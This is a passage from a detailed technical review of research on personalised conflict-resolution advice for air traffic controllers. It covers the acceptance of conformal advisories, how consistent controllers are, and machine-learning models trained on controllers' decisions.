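Westin and colleagues first reported the results in 2013. Hilburn, Westin and Borst followed in 2014 with a journal article, *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, which the thesis chapter is based on. Controllers accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or 66 percent. The table shows agreement in standard deviations above or below the average rating.

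| | Conformal | Nonconformal | Busy traffic | Quiet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Agreement | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

Conformance had a statistically significant effect on all three measures (p = 0.005 for acceptance, 0.001 for agreement and 0.007 for response time). Acceptance was 18 percentage points higher for conformal advisories, an increase of about a third. Another chapter of the thesis gives conformal acceptance as 76.2 percent, but controllers rejected 64 of the 256 conformal advisories, which makes it 75.0 percent.

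Controllers took 6.9 seconds to reject an advisory and 4.7 seconds to accept one. About a third of the difference in response time between conformal and nonconformal advice arose because controllers rejected more of the nonconformal advice. They also responded faster to conformal advice when they made the same decision. They accepted it in 4.4 seconds, compared with 5.0 for nonconformal advice, and rejected it in 6.0 seconds, compared with 7.2.

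Westin had expected controllers to reject nonconformal advice faster, because a large mismatch should be easy to spot. The result may have been the opposite because some of the supposedly conformal advice was a poor match. Controllers had watched each run continue after they solved the conflict, so they may have remembered some of their own solutions as bad and rejected them quickly.

Busy traffic raised acceptance about as much as conformance did. The thesis gives two interpretations. One chapter suggests that controllers under time pressure accepted advice before fully evaluating it. A later chapter argues that they did evaluate it properly, and that in quiet traffic they had time to try alternatives.

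The results by traffic level are inconclusive. In quiet traffic, controllers' agreement with conformal advice was 0.61 standard deviations higher than with nonconformal advice. In busy traffic the gap was only 0.33, which may mean they examined the advice less closely. Yet the gap in response time grew from 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, which suggests they still noticed whether the advice matched their own solutions. Neither change was statistically significant. The busy and quiet conditions also used different conflicts, two each, so some of the apparent effect of traffic may come from their geometry.

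The researchers found no difference between consent and exception, so they combined the two for their analysis. A difference was almost certain not to appear, because the conditions differed only if the 15 seconds ran out, and controllers usually answered in five or six. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how much authority an aid should have.

### Rejecting one's own solution

The researchers were most struck that controllers rejected 64 of the 256 conformal advisories, which replayed the controllers' own solutions. A strong bias against automation probably does not explain these rejections, since controllers also accepted 57 percent of the nonconformal advisories, which the researchers had chosen to differ from what the controller had done.

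The buttons may explain some of the rejections. A controller who liked a right turn but wanted it five degrees larger had to reject the advisory and enter the turn by hand. This counted as a rejection, although the controller had followed most of the advice.

The situation had also changed since the recording. The advice appeared at a fixed moment in each scenario, not necessarily when the controller had originally acted. By then, the controller might have moved other aircraft in the sector differently. If the recorded solution had involved both aircraft, the controller saw only half of it.

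Another possibility is that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way every time. But they would not necessarily reject a solution they no longer preferred, since they rejected only 43 percent of the advice that differed from their earlier solutions. Suppose they rejected their own old solutions at that same rate when they no longer preferred them, as they would a colleague's, and accepted every replay that still suited them. To reject 25 percent of the replays, they would have needed to change their minds about roughly 58 percent of them. That seems high, but it is possible because a match requires the same aircraft, the same type of change and the same direction.

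The experiment cannot separate these explanations from a bias against machines, because controllers believed that all the advice came from a machine. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn later tested whether the supposed source of the advice, the display design or inconsistency could explain the rejections.

### Personal style or a better solution?

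The 18-point difference may also reflect differences in the quality of the solutions, and replay does not rule this out. If some solutions are better than others and most controllers choose them, a controller's own solution will usually be more popular than a contrasting one.

In an invented example, 12 of 16 controllers turn aircraft A right and the other four slow aircraft B. Each controller receives one conformal and one nonconformal advisory, so 12 of the 16 conformal advisories propose the turn, compared with four of the 16 nonconformal ones. Suppose personal style has no effect, and everybody accepts the turn 84 percent of the time and the speed change 47 percent of the time. Controllers would then accept about 75 percent of the conformal advice and 56 percent of the nonconformal advice, almost exactly as in the experiment.

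The real conflicts were open to this problem because, as Westin acknowledges, the geometry of all four favoured certain solutions. In one of them, 73 percent of the recorded solutions sent the same aircraft in front of the other. A good test would look only at controllers with unusual habits and check whether they still preferred their own solution to the popular one. The published comparison combines all controllers, so it shows that they favoured advice matching their earlier choices, but not that they did so because the advice was personal.

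Because the contrasting advice was chosen to differ from the controller's own solution, the experiment also makes conformance look more useful than it might be in practice. A tool that wasn't tailored to a controller's habits would still match them some of the time. If it did so in 40 percent of conflicts, the experiment's figures imply that controllers would accept about 64 percent of its advice. Personalising the tool would then raise acceptance by 11 points rather than 18.

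### An unfamiliar way of working

The habits the researchers recorded were partly new. In the debriefings, several controllers said the display made it easier to use speed changes, which they seldom use in en-route airspace. Several also felt "driven" by the display when they were busy, so that they reacted to it and assessed conflicts less for themselves. Westin later concluded that a solution recorded with one display may no longer suit the same controller using another. A personal model built from today's radar data might therefore need new recordings whenever the equipment changes.

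The simulator also excluded changes of level, which are common in en-route control. The 2011 plan had included a three-dimensional simulation and gave a change of altitude instead of heading as an example of contrasting advice. Without them, the experiment could not test the preference that had divided the controllers in Lisbon and Malmö. Restricting traffic to one level made solutions easier to compare, but probably also made controllers look more alike than they are.

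Sending instructions by data link removed the work of speaking to pilots and checking their replies. In NASA's simulation at Cleveland, controllers had been much more willing to accept a solution when the aircraft had a data link, so acceptance rates with voice radio might be lower for both kinds of advice. Manual runs also always came before aided ones, so practice could have affected how controllers judged the advice.

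Evidence that the result would hold elsewhere is limited. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports a later experiment with nine trainees, who also accepted conformal advice more often. The margin was similar, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to confirm or contradict the earlier result.

### Could familiar advice be too easy to accept?

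The researchers used only safe advisories so that doubts about reliability would not affect the comparison. This meant they could not measure over-reliance, and they also did not measure trust. A controller who accepted a replay in four seconds may have checked it quickly because it was familiar, or hardly checked it.

Controllers could find it easier or harder to notice when conformal advice is wrong. Kirwan and Flynn, who reviewed controllers' strategies for CORA, argued that people would more easily notice a fault in a system that works as they do. Westin warns that a familiar style could hide poor performance and lead controllers to expect too much of the system. An experiment could test this by making some conformal and some nonconformal advisories unsafe and comparing how many of each kind controllers catch.

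Mistakes that the system copies from a controller may be especially hard for that controller to catch. Someone who habitually leaves too little margin in a crosswind is unlikely to object when the system does the same.

Westin suggests that advice that matches a controller's habits may be most valuable when a tool is new. Designers could start with such advice and gradually change it to teach better solutions. The experiment supports at most the first stage of this plan, because it recorded controllers' reactions only during their first week with the aid. It did not test whether they would keep accepting the advice once it began to differ from their own solutions.

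## How consistent controllers are, and whom a system should imitate

In the MUFASA experiment, controllers rejected a quarter of their own replayed solutions. Westin and colleagues tested three possible explanations. Controllers might have distrusted the advice because they thought a machine had produced it, they might not have understood it from the display, or they might not solve the same conflict the same way every time. Inconsistency matters beyond this experiment because a system can copy a controller's habits only if the controller tends to solve similar conflicts in similar ways.

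The participants were fourteen Swedish volunteers, five experienced approach controllers and nine trainees. The method was much the same as in Ireland, but used only one designed conflict. Two aircraft met at right angles at equal speeds, like A and B in the earlier worked example, so the geometry did not favour either one. The conflict appeared four times among other scenarios, and the researchers rotated it by 180 degrees in two of them to disguise it.

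### Advice labelled human or automated

The five experienced controllers each received two advisories that supposedly came from another controller and two that supposedly came from automation. The solutions were the same under both labels.

The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as automation. At MUFASA's overall acceptance rate, they would have accepted about 13, leaving about seven rejections to explain instead of one. Timing may partly explain the high acceptance rate. The advice appeared 20 seconds into each run, whereas the same controllers working by hand had first acted after 53 seconds on average, so many of them probably had no solution of their own yet to compare it with.

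The controllers' answers to questionnaires did not match their behaviour. On a 12-item trust questionnaire, they reported high trust in both sources, with no notable difference between them. But when they compared the two directly, by marking a line that ran from one to the other, on average they rated the human's solutions as more like their own (by 19 percent), more efficient (8.6 percent) and safer (6.6 percent). Two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout, so these differences reflect the views of the other three.

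Two controllers said they had accepted advice they did not agree with. One commented, "Had no reason to distrust them." At least some accepted advice without inspecting the conflict, although Westin's wording is unclear about whether all five did. Controllers can evidently accept most advice while checking very little of it. They may mildly prefer human advice, but a study with five people and one rejection cannot show whether such a preference affected the MUFASA results.

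### A fuller display

The nine trainees described in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* tested the display. MUFASA's ring display, called the "heading band", covered only the aircraft's current speed. To check another speed, controllers had to change it with the mouse wheel in steps of 10 knots. The alternative display showed the aircraft's whole range of speeds at once. Each nearby aircraft creates a triangular forbidden zone on this display. The triangle opens towards the other aircraft and is wider when that aircraft is closer.

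The researchers expected conformance to matter only with the heading band, because the triangles would make unfamiliar advice easier to understand. The results did not support this. The trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories and 12 of 18 nonconformal ones.

In questionnaires, though, the trainees clearly preferred the triangles for understanding why the system had suggested a solution and for seeing what else was possible, although they found the triangles more cluttered. With the triangles, they opened the diagram less often (a median of 33 times instead of 37) and used more speed changes. Neither difference was statistically significant, and three trainees accounted for most of the extra speed changes. If the triangles did lead trainees to change speed more often, some of the "conformal" advice no longer matched what they would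 have done, because the researchers had recorded it while the trainees were using the heading band.

A trainee could see that a right turn was clear of conflict, but neither display explained why the system had chosen it over another safe solution, such as a left turn or a change of speed. The study compared two views of the traffic, and an explanation of the advice itself might have had a different effect.

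### How Westin coded the solutions

To measure consistency, Westin went back to the conflicts that people had solved by hand. The 16 Irish participants, who had each met four different conflicts four times, produced 255 usable solutions, and the Swedes produced 56. Westin described each solution as five decisions, from the broadest to the most detailed. The last four were which aircraft to move, whether to change its heading, speed or both, in which direction, and by how much.

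The broadest decision was harder to define, so Westin tried three definitions: whether the controller moved one aircraft or both, whether the first aircraft they moved passed in front of or behind the other, and which aircraft ended up ahead. The definitions can give different results, as the conflict between A and B shows.

| Instruction | The aircraft that turns passes | Aircraft that ends up ahead |
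|---|---|---|
| Turn A right | Behind | B |
| Turn A left | In front | A |
| Turn B right | In front | B |
| Turn B left | Behind | A |

Three of the 14 Swedes turned aircraft A right to pass behind B twice, and turned B left to pass behind A twice. They were perfectly consistent if consistency means always turning one aircraft behind the other, but inconsistent if it means always letting the same aircraft go ahead.

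Westin counted people as consistent if they made the same choice in at least three of the four repetitions. To be consistent on a detailed decision, they also had to repeat all the broader ones.

### What controllers repeated

The table gives the share of people who were consistent on the broadest decision, under each definition.

| | One aircraft or both | In front or behind | Which aircraft ends up ahead |
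|---|---|---|---|
| Irish group, conflict 1 | 56% | 50% | 94% |
| Irish group, conflict 2 | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| Irish group, conflict 3 | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Irish group, conflict 4 | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Swedish trainees (9 people) | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Swedish experienced controllers (5 people) | 40% | 100% | 60% |

Controllers were much less consistent when their solutions were compared in detail. When solutions had to match on everything from the number of aircraft moved to the direction of the change, only one of the 16 Irish participants was consistent in conflict 2, and five were in conflict 4. The 63 attempts at conflict 2 produced 32 different solutions, even ignoring exact headings. Among the 14 Swedish participants, one was consistent down to direction. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst,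 2015) had reported three, based only on the first instruction. No participant's exact headings or speeds formed a stable pattern, even when grouped into steps of 10 degrees or 10 knots.

The percentages for the broad choices are less impressive than they look, because someone who chose between "in front" and "behind" by tossing a coin would make the same choice at least three times out of four in 62.5 percent of cases. A tendency that everyone shares can also look like a personal habit. In conflict 2, the Irish group sent the first aircraft in front 78 percent of the time. If each person had chosen "in front" at random with that probability, about 82 percent of them would have made the same choice at least three times out of four, but only 63 percent did. The same calculation for all four conflicts predicts an average of 74 percent, and the actual average was 67. The Irish data therefore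 contain no sign of personal styles on this choice beyond the group's shared tendency.

The Swedish data are better evidence. Eleven of the 14 people were consistent about passing in front or behind, and six of them made the same choice all four times. If the choices were random coin tosses, fewer than two people on average would do that, and six or more would do it in only about one in 200 experiments. Four of the six always passed behind and two always passed in front, so they had real habits that were not all the same.

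Which aircraft they moved seems to have mattered less. Eight of the 14 started with each aircraft twice. They may have picked at random, which would give an even split 37.5 percent of the time, or they may have followed a habit tied to the screen. Because of the rotation, a controller who always moved the aircraft lower on the screen would have moved each one twice.

All three people who were inconsistent about passing in front or behind were trainees. This fits the idea that styles develop with experience, but even if inconsistency had nothing to do with experience, three inconsistent people out of the 14 would all be trainees 23 percent of the time.

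People also varied in when they acted. Eight of the Swedes first acted within the same 15-second window in every repetition, while the others spread their actions over 22 to 35 seconds. Westin found no link between when people acted and which solution they chose. This helps designers because the same type of advice could stay suitable for a while, although a later turn would still need to be larger.

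A designer could not have learned these habits just by asking. When the Swedes saw a picture of the conflict after the simulation, four said they would send one particular aircraft behind the other. Nobody proposed the reverse, although it had made up about a third of all solutions in the simulation.

### Does inconsistency explain the rejections?

By the earlier estimate, the MUFASA controllers would have needed to change their minds about 58 percent of the replays to produce the observed rejections. That seemed high, but choosing a different aircraft, type of manoeuvre or direction counted as a change of mind, and these are the details that people varied. Inconsistency is therefore the best supported of the three explanations.

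This explanation is still only plausible. A direct test would check whether controllers mostly rejected their own solutions to the conflicts they had solved inconsistently. Westin also points to a different problem, which is that the researchers built all the conformal advice from the detailed list of aircraft, type and direction. That list may have missed the real habit of a controller who followed a rule such as "pass behind, whichever aircraft I move".

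### When personal and group advice can exist

Personal advice requires a controller who is consistent, while group advice requires controllers who agree with one another. If they agree completely, personal advice is still possible but adds nothing, because it is the same as group advice.

A hypothetical group of ten controllers shows how the two conditions interact. Each controller has a usual choice, and group advice follows the most common one. The table shows how often the advice matches what a controller would have done at that moment.

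| Habits in the group | Personal advice matches | Group advice matches |
|---|---|---|
| Six usually pass behind and four in front, each 90% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Six usually pass behind and four in front, each 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| All ten pass behind 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |

Personalising is worth 32 percentage points of matching in the first group, 8 in the second and nothing in the third.

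Real conflicts differ in the same way. In the Irish group's conflict 4, all 16 participants consistently put the same aircraft ahead, so group advice about the final arrangement would have suited everybody. In conflict 3, seven consistently passed in front, five consistently passed behind and four had no consistent choice, so group advice would have gone against the habit of at least five people. Among the Swedes, seven consistently passed behind, four consistently passed in front and three had no consistent choice.

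A system could learn from these data that a controller likes to pass behind, but not that the same controller turns aircraft by 20 degrees, because nobody did so reliably. It would have to calculate the size of the turn or take it from a group average. Realistic personal advice therefore combines the person's general plan with the program's numbers. The studies did not examine whether people are more consistent in the margin they aim for than in the turn they use to get it, which was left to the later experiment with 34 controllers.

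Four repetitions are also very few for learning anyone's habits. Westin would have preferred about 20 for each conflict. Optimised advice avoids the problem because it needs only a measure of what counts as a good solution, and doesn't depend on controllers being consistent or agreeing with each other.

### Personal, group or uniform advice

The main argument for personal advice is that it could help controllers through their first weeks with a new tool. Westin and colleagues describe a circular problem: controllers may not trust a tool until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. Familiar advice might get them to start using it.

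However, conformal advice had a clear advantage only in MUFASA. Among the trainees the difference was two advisories, and among the experienced Swedish controllers there was none. Personal advice also requires recordings of each new user, so the tool cannot offer it on the first day unless someone has already collected them. Any advantage may also fade as users learn from experience how well the tool works.

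A more basic objection is that controllers don't need a machine to tell them what they would have done anyway. Westin replies that the machine could reach the same decision faster and free the controller's attention for other traffic. It could also be more consistent than the controller. "Bootstrapping" models estimate how an expert weighs the evidence, then apply those weights the same way every time, unaffected by tiredness or distraction. This could help, given how much controllers varied. But such a model ignores any factor its builders left out, and some of the variation may have been sensible adjustment to the surrounding traffic.

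The strongest argument for group advice is teamwork. Two controllers share responsibility for a sector, and someone else takes over at the end of a shift. If the departing controller has turned aircraft A right to pass behind aircraft B, the newcomer needs to recognise the plan and know what comes next. That is easier if everyone's tool suggests the same kind of solution. Controllers already differ and still manage handovers, but personal advice could preserve habits that training and teamwork would otherwise gradually remove.

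Group advice also lets designers leave out bad habits. CORA's designers looked for around four good solutions to each conflict that would suit most controllers, and considered 80 percent a reasonable target. Deciding who belongs to the group is difficult, however, because controllers in Lisbon and Malmö had different preferences. A habit can also be bad even if a whole centre shares it.

Uniform advice would be the same for everyone, whether it comes from a written procedure or a computed optimum. Standard procedures make people predictable and let managers set one limit on how much traffic a sector can take. With tools tailored to each controller, that limit might depend on who was on duty. Westin cites the airliner cockpit as a workplace where uniformity has traditionally served safety well.

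When two aircraft cross at right angles, ICAO's rules of the air already provide a uniform rule, under which the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way. In the worked example, A would give way to B, most naturally by turning right to pass behind it. About a third of the Swedish solutions fitted this rule, so advice based on it would have contradicted the other two-thirds. Supporters of uniform advice can argue that controllers should therefore be trained better. Critics can reply that most of the other solutions were also safe, and that controllers may ignore important advice from a tool that contradicts them on harmless points.

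Westin suggests avoiding the choice by showing controllers which headings and speeds are safe and letting them pick. The solution space diagram gives everyone the same information and lets each controller work in their own style. However, it takes time to use, and controllers will lack that time if traffic grows as planners expect.

### The cost of copying mistakes

Even when a controller's mistakes are rare, a system that copies them loses much of its value as a second opinion.

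Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller and an adviser each choose a wrong solution in 2 percent of conflicts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, of conflicts. If the adviser is an exact copy of the controller, it is wrong whenever the controller is, so both are wrong in 2 percent of conflicts.

| Share of the controller's mistakes that the adviser also makes | Both wrong, per 10,000 conflicts |
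|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 4 |
| 25% | 50 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 200 |

An adviser that repeats only a quarter of the controller's mistakes still shares more than twelve times as many errors with the controller as an independent adviser would.

Independent advice can also introduce errors. In these 10,000 conflicts, an independent adviser would be right in 196 cases where the controller was wrong, and could prevent those errors. It would also be wrong in 196 cases where the controller was right, and could mislead them, whereas an exact copy of the controller would do neither. Independent advice therefore reduces errors only if the controller settles more than half of these disagreements correctly. If they settled three-quarters correctly, the final number of errors would fall from 200 to 102.

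In practice, most disagreements would be between two safe solutions. A controller who sees many of those may stop treating a disagreement as a warning, much as people can with false alarms. This strengthens the case for personal advice. Westin argues that a system able to work out a controller's usual solution should also be able to check it, and should propose something else when it is unsuitable. If the system departed from the usual solution only for a reason, each departure would be worth noticing. However, the check has to be independent of the controller's habits, and it will catch only the faults its designers defined. It would reject a turn that leads to a loss of separation, but might accept a habit of leaving legal but very small margins.

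### Trust that reliability has not earned

Westin's most serious warning is that conformance may increase trust and acceptance whether or not the system is reliable, because a system that solves problems the way its user does seems competent to that user. Westin cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although these features do not improve driving.

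People sometimes expect machines to be perfect and lose trust abruptly when they are not. Westin speculates that a system that seems more human might avoid this, because people would expect it to make mistakes and keep checking it. The three simulations cannot test this idea, since every advisory in them was safe.

Westin also asks what would happen if controllers knew that the advice came from a model of themselves. The researchers hid this from them in all three simulations. Controllers who mistake the model for an independent adviser may take its agreement as confirmation, which they would have good reason not to do if they knew it was a copy of them.

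## Models trained on controllers' decisions

In Westin's simulations, the personal advice came from recordings of conflicts the controller had already solved. A working tool would also have to advise on new conflicts, so it would need a model that predicts what its user would do. One way to build such a model is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the person's recorded choices. Groups at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore have tried this. Their models often predict a controller's choices well in familiar traffic, but a prediction close to the controller's choice can still leave two aircraft in conflict.

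### Learning from pictures of the solution space

At Delft, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues modelled the decisions of 12 university staff and students (*Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, 2020). Six were novices and six had taken an introductory course in air traffic control, according to van Rooijen's master's thesis, *Personalized Automation for Air Traffic Control using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Each person controlled a simulated sector in four 20-minute runs. All aircraft flew at the same level, and each run contained ten designed conflicts between crossing aircraft. Participants could change an aircraft's heading or speed, or send it straight to its exit point with a "direct-to" command.

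Whenever a participant gave an aircraft a command, the simulator saved the command with a picture of that aircraft's solution space diagram. The colour of each forbidden zone showed how urgent the conflict was, with red for the most urgent. A green line showed the aircraft's current heading and speed, and a blue line showed the direction of its exit. The researchers rotated each picture so that the aircraft pointed upwards, then cut off the lower half, because controllers rarely turn an aircraft by more than 90 degrees. The experiment produced about 230 pictures per participant, each labelled with the participant's command.

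A convolutional neural network learns from pictures by sliding small filters across them, in this case two pixels by two. The first filters respond to simple features such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The last layer gives each possible answer j a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer j = e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_k)

If the scores are 2 for a heading change, 1 for a speed change and 0 for direct-to, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The penalty during training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the participant's actual command. It would be 0.41 if the participant had changed the heading and 2.41 if they had used direct-to. The computer repeatedly adjusts the filters to reduce the average penalty.

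Each participant had three networks, which predicted the type, direction and size of a command. The size network predicted only broad ranges, which for turns were up to 10 degrees, 10 to 45 degrees and more than 45 degrees. None of the networks predicted which aircraft the participant would move or when, since the input already contained this information. Every picture came from the moment of a command and showed the aircraft that received it.

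The researchers trained the networks on the first three runs and tested them on the fourth. They mainly used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), because plain accuracy flatters a model when one answer is much more common than the other. For two possible answers,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose a person gives 80 heading commands and 20 speed commands. A model that always predicts "heading" is 80 percent accurate, but its MCC counts as 0. A model that correctly predicts 72 of the heading commands and 10 of the speed commands is only slightly more accurate, at 82 percent, but its MCC is 0.42.

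| Average over 12 participants | Type | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% | 76% |

The prediction of a complete heading command is correct only if all three networks are right. Van Rooijen multiplied the three accuracies and found that this would happen between 22 and 58 percent of the time, depending on the participant. The calculation assumes that the networks' errors are independent.

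### Personal models against pooled ones

To test whether the models had learned personal styles, van Rooijen and colleagues also trained five general models on random samples of all participants' decisions. The personal models were 76 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for the general models, and their MCC was 0.08 higher on average (p = 0.02). For two participants, the personal model performed the same as or worse than the general ones.

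Each general model received only about as many examples as a personal model. This is a fair way to test whether people differ, but a designer choosing between the two approaches could train a general model on everyone's data, about 12 times as much in this experiment. The extra data might close a gap of five percentage points.

The researchers also tested each personal model on the other participants' decisions. One person's model scored 0.72 on that person's own test run but averaged only 0.37 on other people's, so it had learned something specific to that person. Five of the 12 models did best on their own person's data. The other seven performed about equally well on everyone's.

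Models of more consistent people were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75. This supports Westin's argument that personal advice requires consistent controllers, although the measure of consistency was crude. For type and direction, it was the share of a person's commands that used their most common choice. Like Westin's detailed coding, it could miss a habit such as always passing behind the other aircraft. All the crossing traffic in the experiment came from the east, which reduced this problem.

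Half the participants could see the solution space diagram only in the first two runs, and the other half only in the last two. The test run therefore used a different display from most of the training data, which may have lowered the accuracy if people change their style with the display, as Westin suspected. But the test run also repeated a traffic scenario that the participant had already met, which may have raised the accuracy.

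The networks also had no memory. Some participants planned several steps ahead, for instance by deliberately turning an aircraft into the forbidden zone of a distant aircraft while they dealt with a nearer one. Such a turn looks like a mistake in a single picture. Professional controllers might be easier to model because they are more consistent, but van Rooijen expected that their training might also make them more alike, in which case a personal model would add less.

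In an earlier Delft project, *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*, Regtuit and colleagues described automation based on the operator's own decisions, but their reinforcement-learning agent reproduced controllers' shared "best practices". The agent dealt with two aircraft crossing at 45, 90 or 135 degrees and could move only one of them. The designer builds the preferred style into the agent's score, so the agent doesn't need hundreds of examples from each user, but its advice follows the group's style instead of each controller's. The agent learned from artificial traffic, so the project did not establish whether real controllers are consistent enough to copy.

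### Predicting a whole manoeuvre

Guleria (2024) tried to predict the choices that the Delft networks took as given. The doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, draws on work in Singapore with Sameer Alam and others. Eight controllers with 2 to 30 years' experience solved conflicts in a simulated sector of Singapore's airspace, using a realistic radar display. To resolve a conflict, they turned one aircraft off its route, then back to rejoin it at a waypoint.

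Two of the controllers knew the airspace. The senior one, who had 23 years of experience, solved 612 conflicts, and the junior one, who had two, solved 571. The other six did not know the airspace and solved 398 in total.

The senior controller usually moved the aircraft that was farther from the crossing point, but the junior one did so 43 percent of the time. The junior controller also acted about two minutes earlier on average and took aircraft farther off their routes. The other six made smaller turns, averaging 11 to 18 degrees, compared with 36 for the senior controller and 32 for the junior one. Guleria therefore built a personal model for each of the two controllers who knew the airspace and a group model for the other six. Familiarity with the airspace may explain why the six differed from the other two, but it cannot explain the differences between those two.

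Each model makes five predictions in sequence, and each prediction becomes an input to the next. The method, a random forest, combines the answers of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts a conflict by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the crossing angle is above a certain value. Guleria split the data into five parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other four.

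| Prediction | Senior controller | Junior controller | Group of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft to move (share correct) | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Where to begin the manoeuvre (average error) | 4.3 nm | 3.5 nm | 5.3 nm |
| Heading (average error) | 5.5° | 5.2° | 5.3° |
| Greatest distance from the route (average error) | 1.2 nm | 1.6 nm | 1.8 nm |
| Where to rejoin the route (share correct) | 93.9% | 99.2% | 77.1% |

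At 480 knots, the errors in predicting where a manoeuvre would begin equal 26 to 40 seconds of flight. The group model was least accurate at predicting where aircraft would rejoin their routes, partly because the six controllers had different habits. For one crossing, two of them consistently chose the same waypoint, while another alternated between two waypoints. Guleria also attributed the model's poor predictions of this point to the small and uneven samples.

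Guleria compared the random forest with two other learning methods, XGBoost and support vector machines, which did almost as well. On the choice of aircraft, the three methods averaged 93.6, 93.4 and 92.4 percent. Comparison with a simpler baseline is more informative about what the models learned. For the junior controller, always predicting "the closer aircraft" would have been right 57 percent of the time. For the group of six, the model did no better than always predicting their average turn of about 15 degrees in the right direction, which would have missed by roughly 5 degrees, judging by the published averages and spreads.

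The figures for the choice of aircraft may also overstate the model's accuracy. According to the thesis's list of inputs, the first prediction used the distances of the manoeuvred aircraft and the other aircraft from the crossing point at the moment the manoeuvred aircraft began to turn. Comparing these distances nearly reveals whether the controller moved the farther aircraft or the closer one. Most of the model's mistakes came when the two distances were similar, which fits this explanation. A live system would not have this information before the controller acted, so unless Guleria calculated these inputs differently, the model would probably be less accurate in use.

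Guleria also compared the predicted paths with a computed optimum, the safe solution that took the least time. The measure was the Fréchet distance, which is the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other if neither could turn back. The predicted paths were closer to the controllers' own than the optimum was. However, a model of a different controller might have passed the same test, so Van Rooijen's test on other people's decisions is a better check of personal style.

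In a later experiment, professional controllers considered both their own strategies and the models' solutions. They chose solutions that matched their own strategies in over 70 percent of scenarios. This result is encouraging, but choosing a preferred solution is easier than deciding whether to accept advice while managing traffic.

### Learning from one controller's 500 solutions

Another team at the same university combined imitation with trial and error. In *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, Tran, Pham and colleagues showed one controller 500 conflicts, each with three other aircraft nearby. The controller solved each one by dragging a turning point on the screen until the conflict warning disappeared. The agent learned only from these finished solutions, because the controller did not correct its proposals.

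The researchers used 400 of the conflicts for training. For each, the agent tried up to 20 turning points, and each attempt received a penalty:

penalty = λ₁ × (shortfall in separation) + λ₂ × (distance from the controller's turning point)

The separation term is zero if all the aircraft stay far enough apart. The researchers gave it much more weight than the distance term, so the agent learned first to avoid conflicts and then to resemble the controller.

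On the remaining 100 conflicts, more than 65 percent of the agent's turning points were within about 10 nm of the controller's. This is a loose standard because a prediction with no turn at all could meet it, although the separation term would discourage such a prediction. For example, if an aircraft turns right by 15 degrees and flies 35 nm before turning back, its turning point is only 9 nm from the original route.

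Guleria tried a similar method on the senior controller's data. The agent's score had separate penalties for straying from the controller's path and from the original route. A designer could change the weights of these penalties to move the agent gradually from personalised advice towards the most efficient advice.

### Few examples and unfamiliar traffic

Personal models have to learn from very little data. At Delft, the MCC could shift by more than 0.2 depending on which part of a person's data the researchers held back for checking. That shift is much larger than the average advantage of personal models. Radar archives contain far more data, but Guleria notes that controllers turn aircraft for many reasons, so turns meant to solve a conflict are hard to pick out.

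More detailed advice probably needs even more examples. In another Delft thesis, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, Kloosterman (2022) pointed out that a controller advised to turn an aircraft by 10 to 45 degrees still has to find a safe heading. Kloosterman's network predicts an exact heading and speed instead. Kloosterman trained it on about 10,000 conflicts for each of two strategies, all solved by an algorithm. At the rate of van Rooijen's experiment, a person would need more than 330 hours to solve that many.

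Even with so much data, the network performed poorly on unfamiliar traffic. One strategy was to act 2.5 minutes before the loss of separation and aim for a 10 nm gap. For this strategy, the middle half of the network's heading errors spanned 3.9 degrees on traffic like that in its training, and 10.7 degrees when Kloosterman reversed the direction in which the controlled aircraft crossed the same airspace. For the other strategy, which was to act earlier, the span grew from 2.9 to 5.9 degrees.

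The Singapore models have not been tested as severely. Guleria added random noise to the inputs and found that the models performed well until the noise reached 10 percent, but this produces only small variations on known conflicts. Tran and colleagues gave their agent more varied conflicts, at all angles and without fixed routes, but all the aircraft flew at the same speed and each scenario began with a single conflict.

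### Several right answers

A conflict with several good solutions makes a model harder to train and to score. Suppose a controller facing the worked conflict turns aircraft A right by 15 degrees half the time and left by 15 degrees the other half, and both turns are safe. A model trained to minimise its squared error, as Kloosterman's was, will predict the average of the two, which is no turn, and A will fly into B. Kloosterman's algorithm probably avoided this by being more consistent than a person. A model that chooses between "left" and "right" also avoids it, but will still be scored as wrong half the time, though both answers are safe.

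The size of an error is therefore a poor measure of its danger. Suppose this time the controller would turn A right by 15 degrees, five minutes before the aircraft would meet.

| Model's prediction | Error | Resulting CPA |
|---|---|---|
| Right 15 degrees | 0 degrees | 7.4 nm |
| Right 20 degrees | 5 degrees | 9.8 nm |
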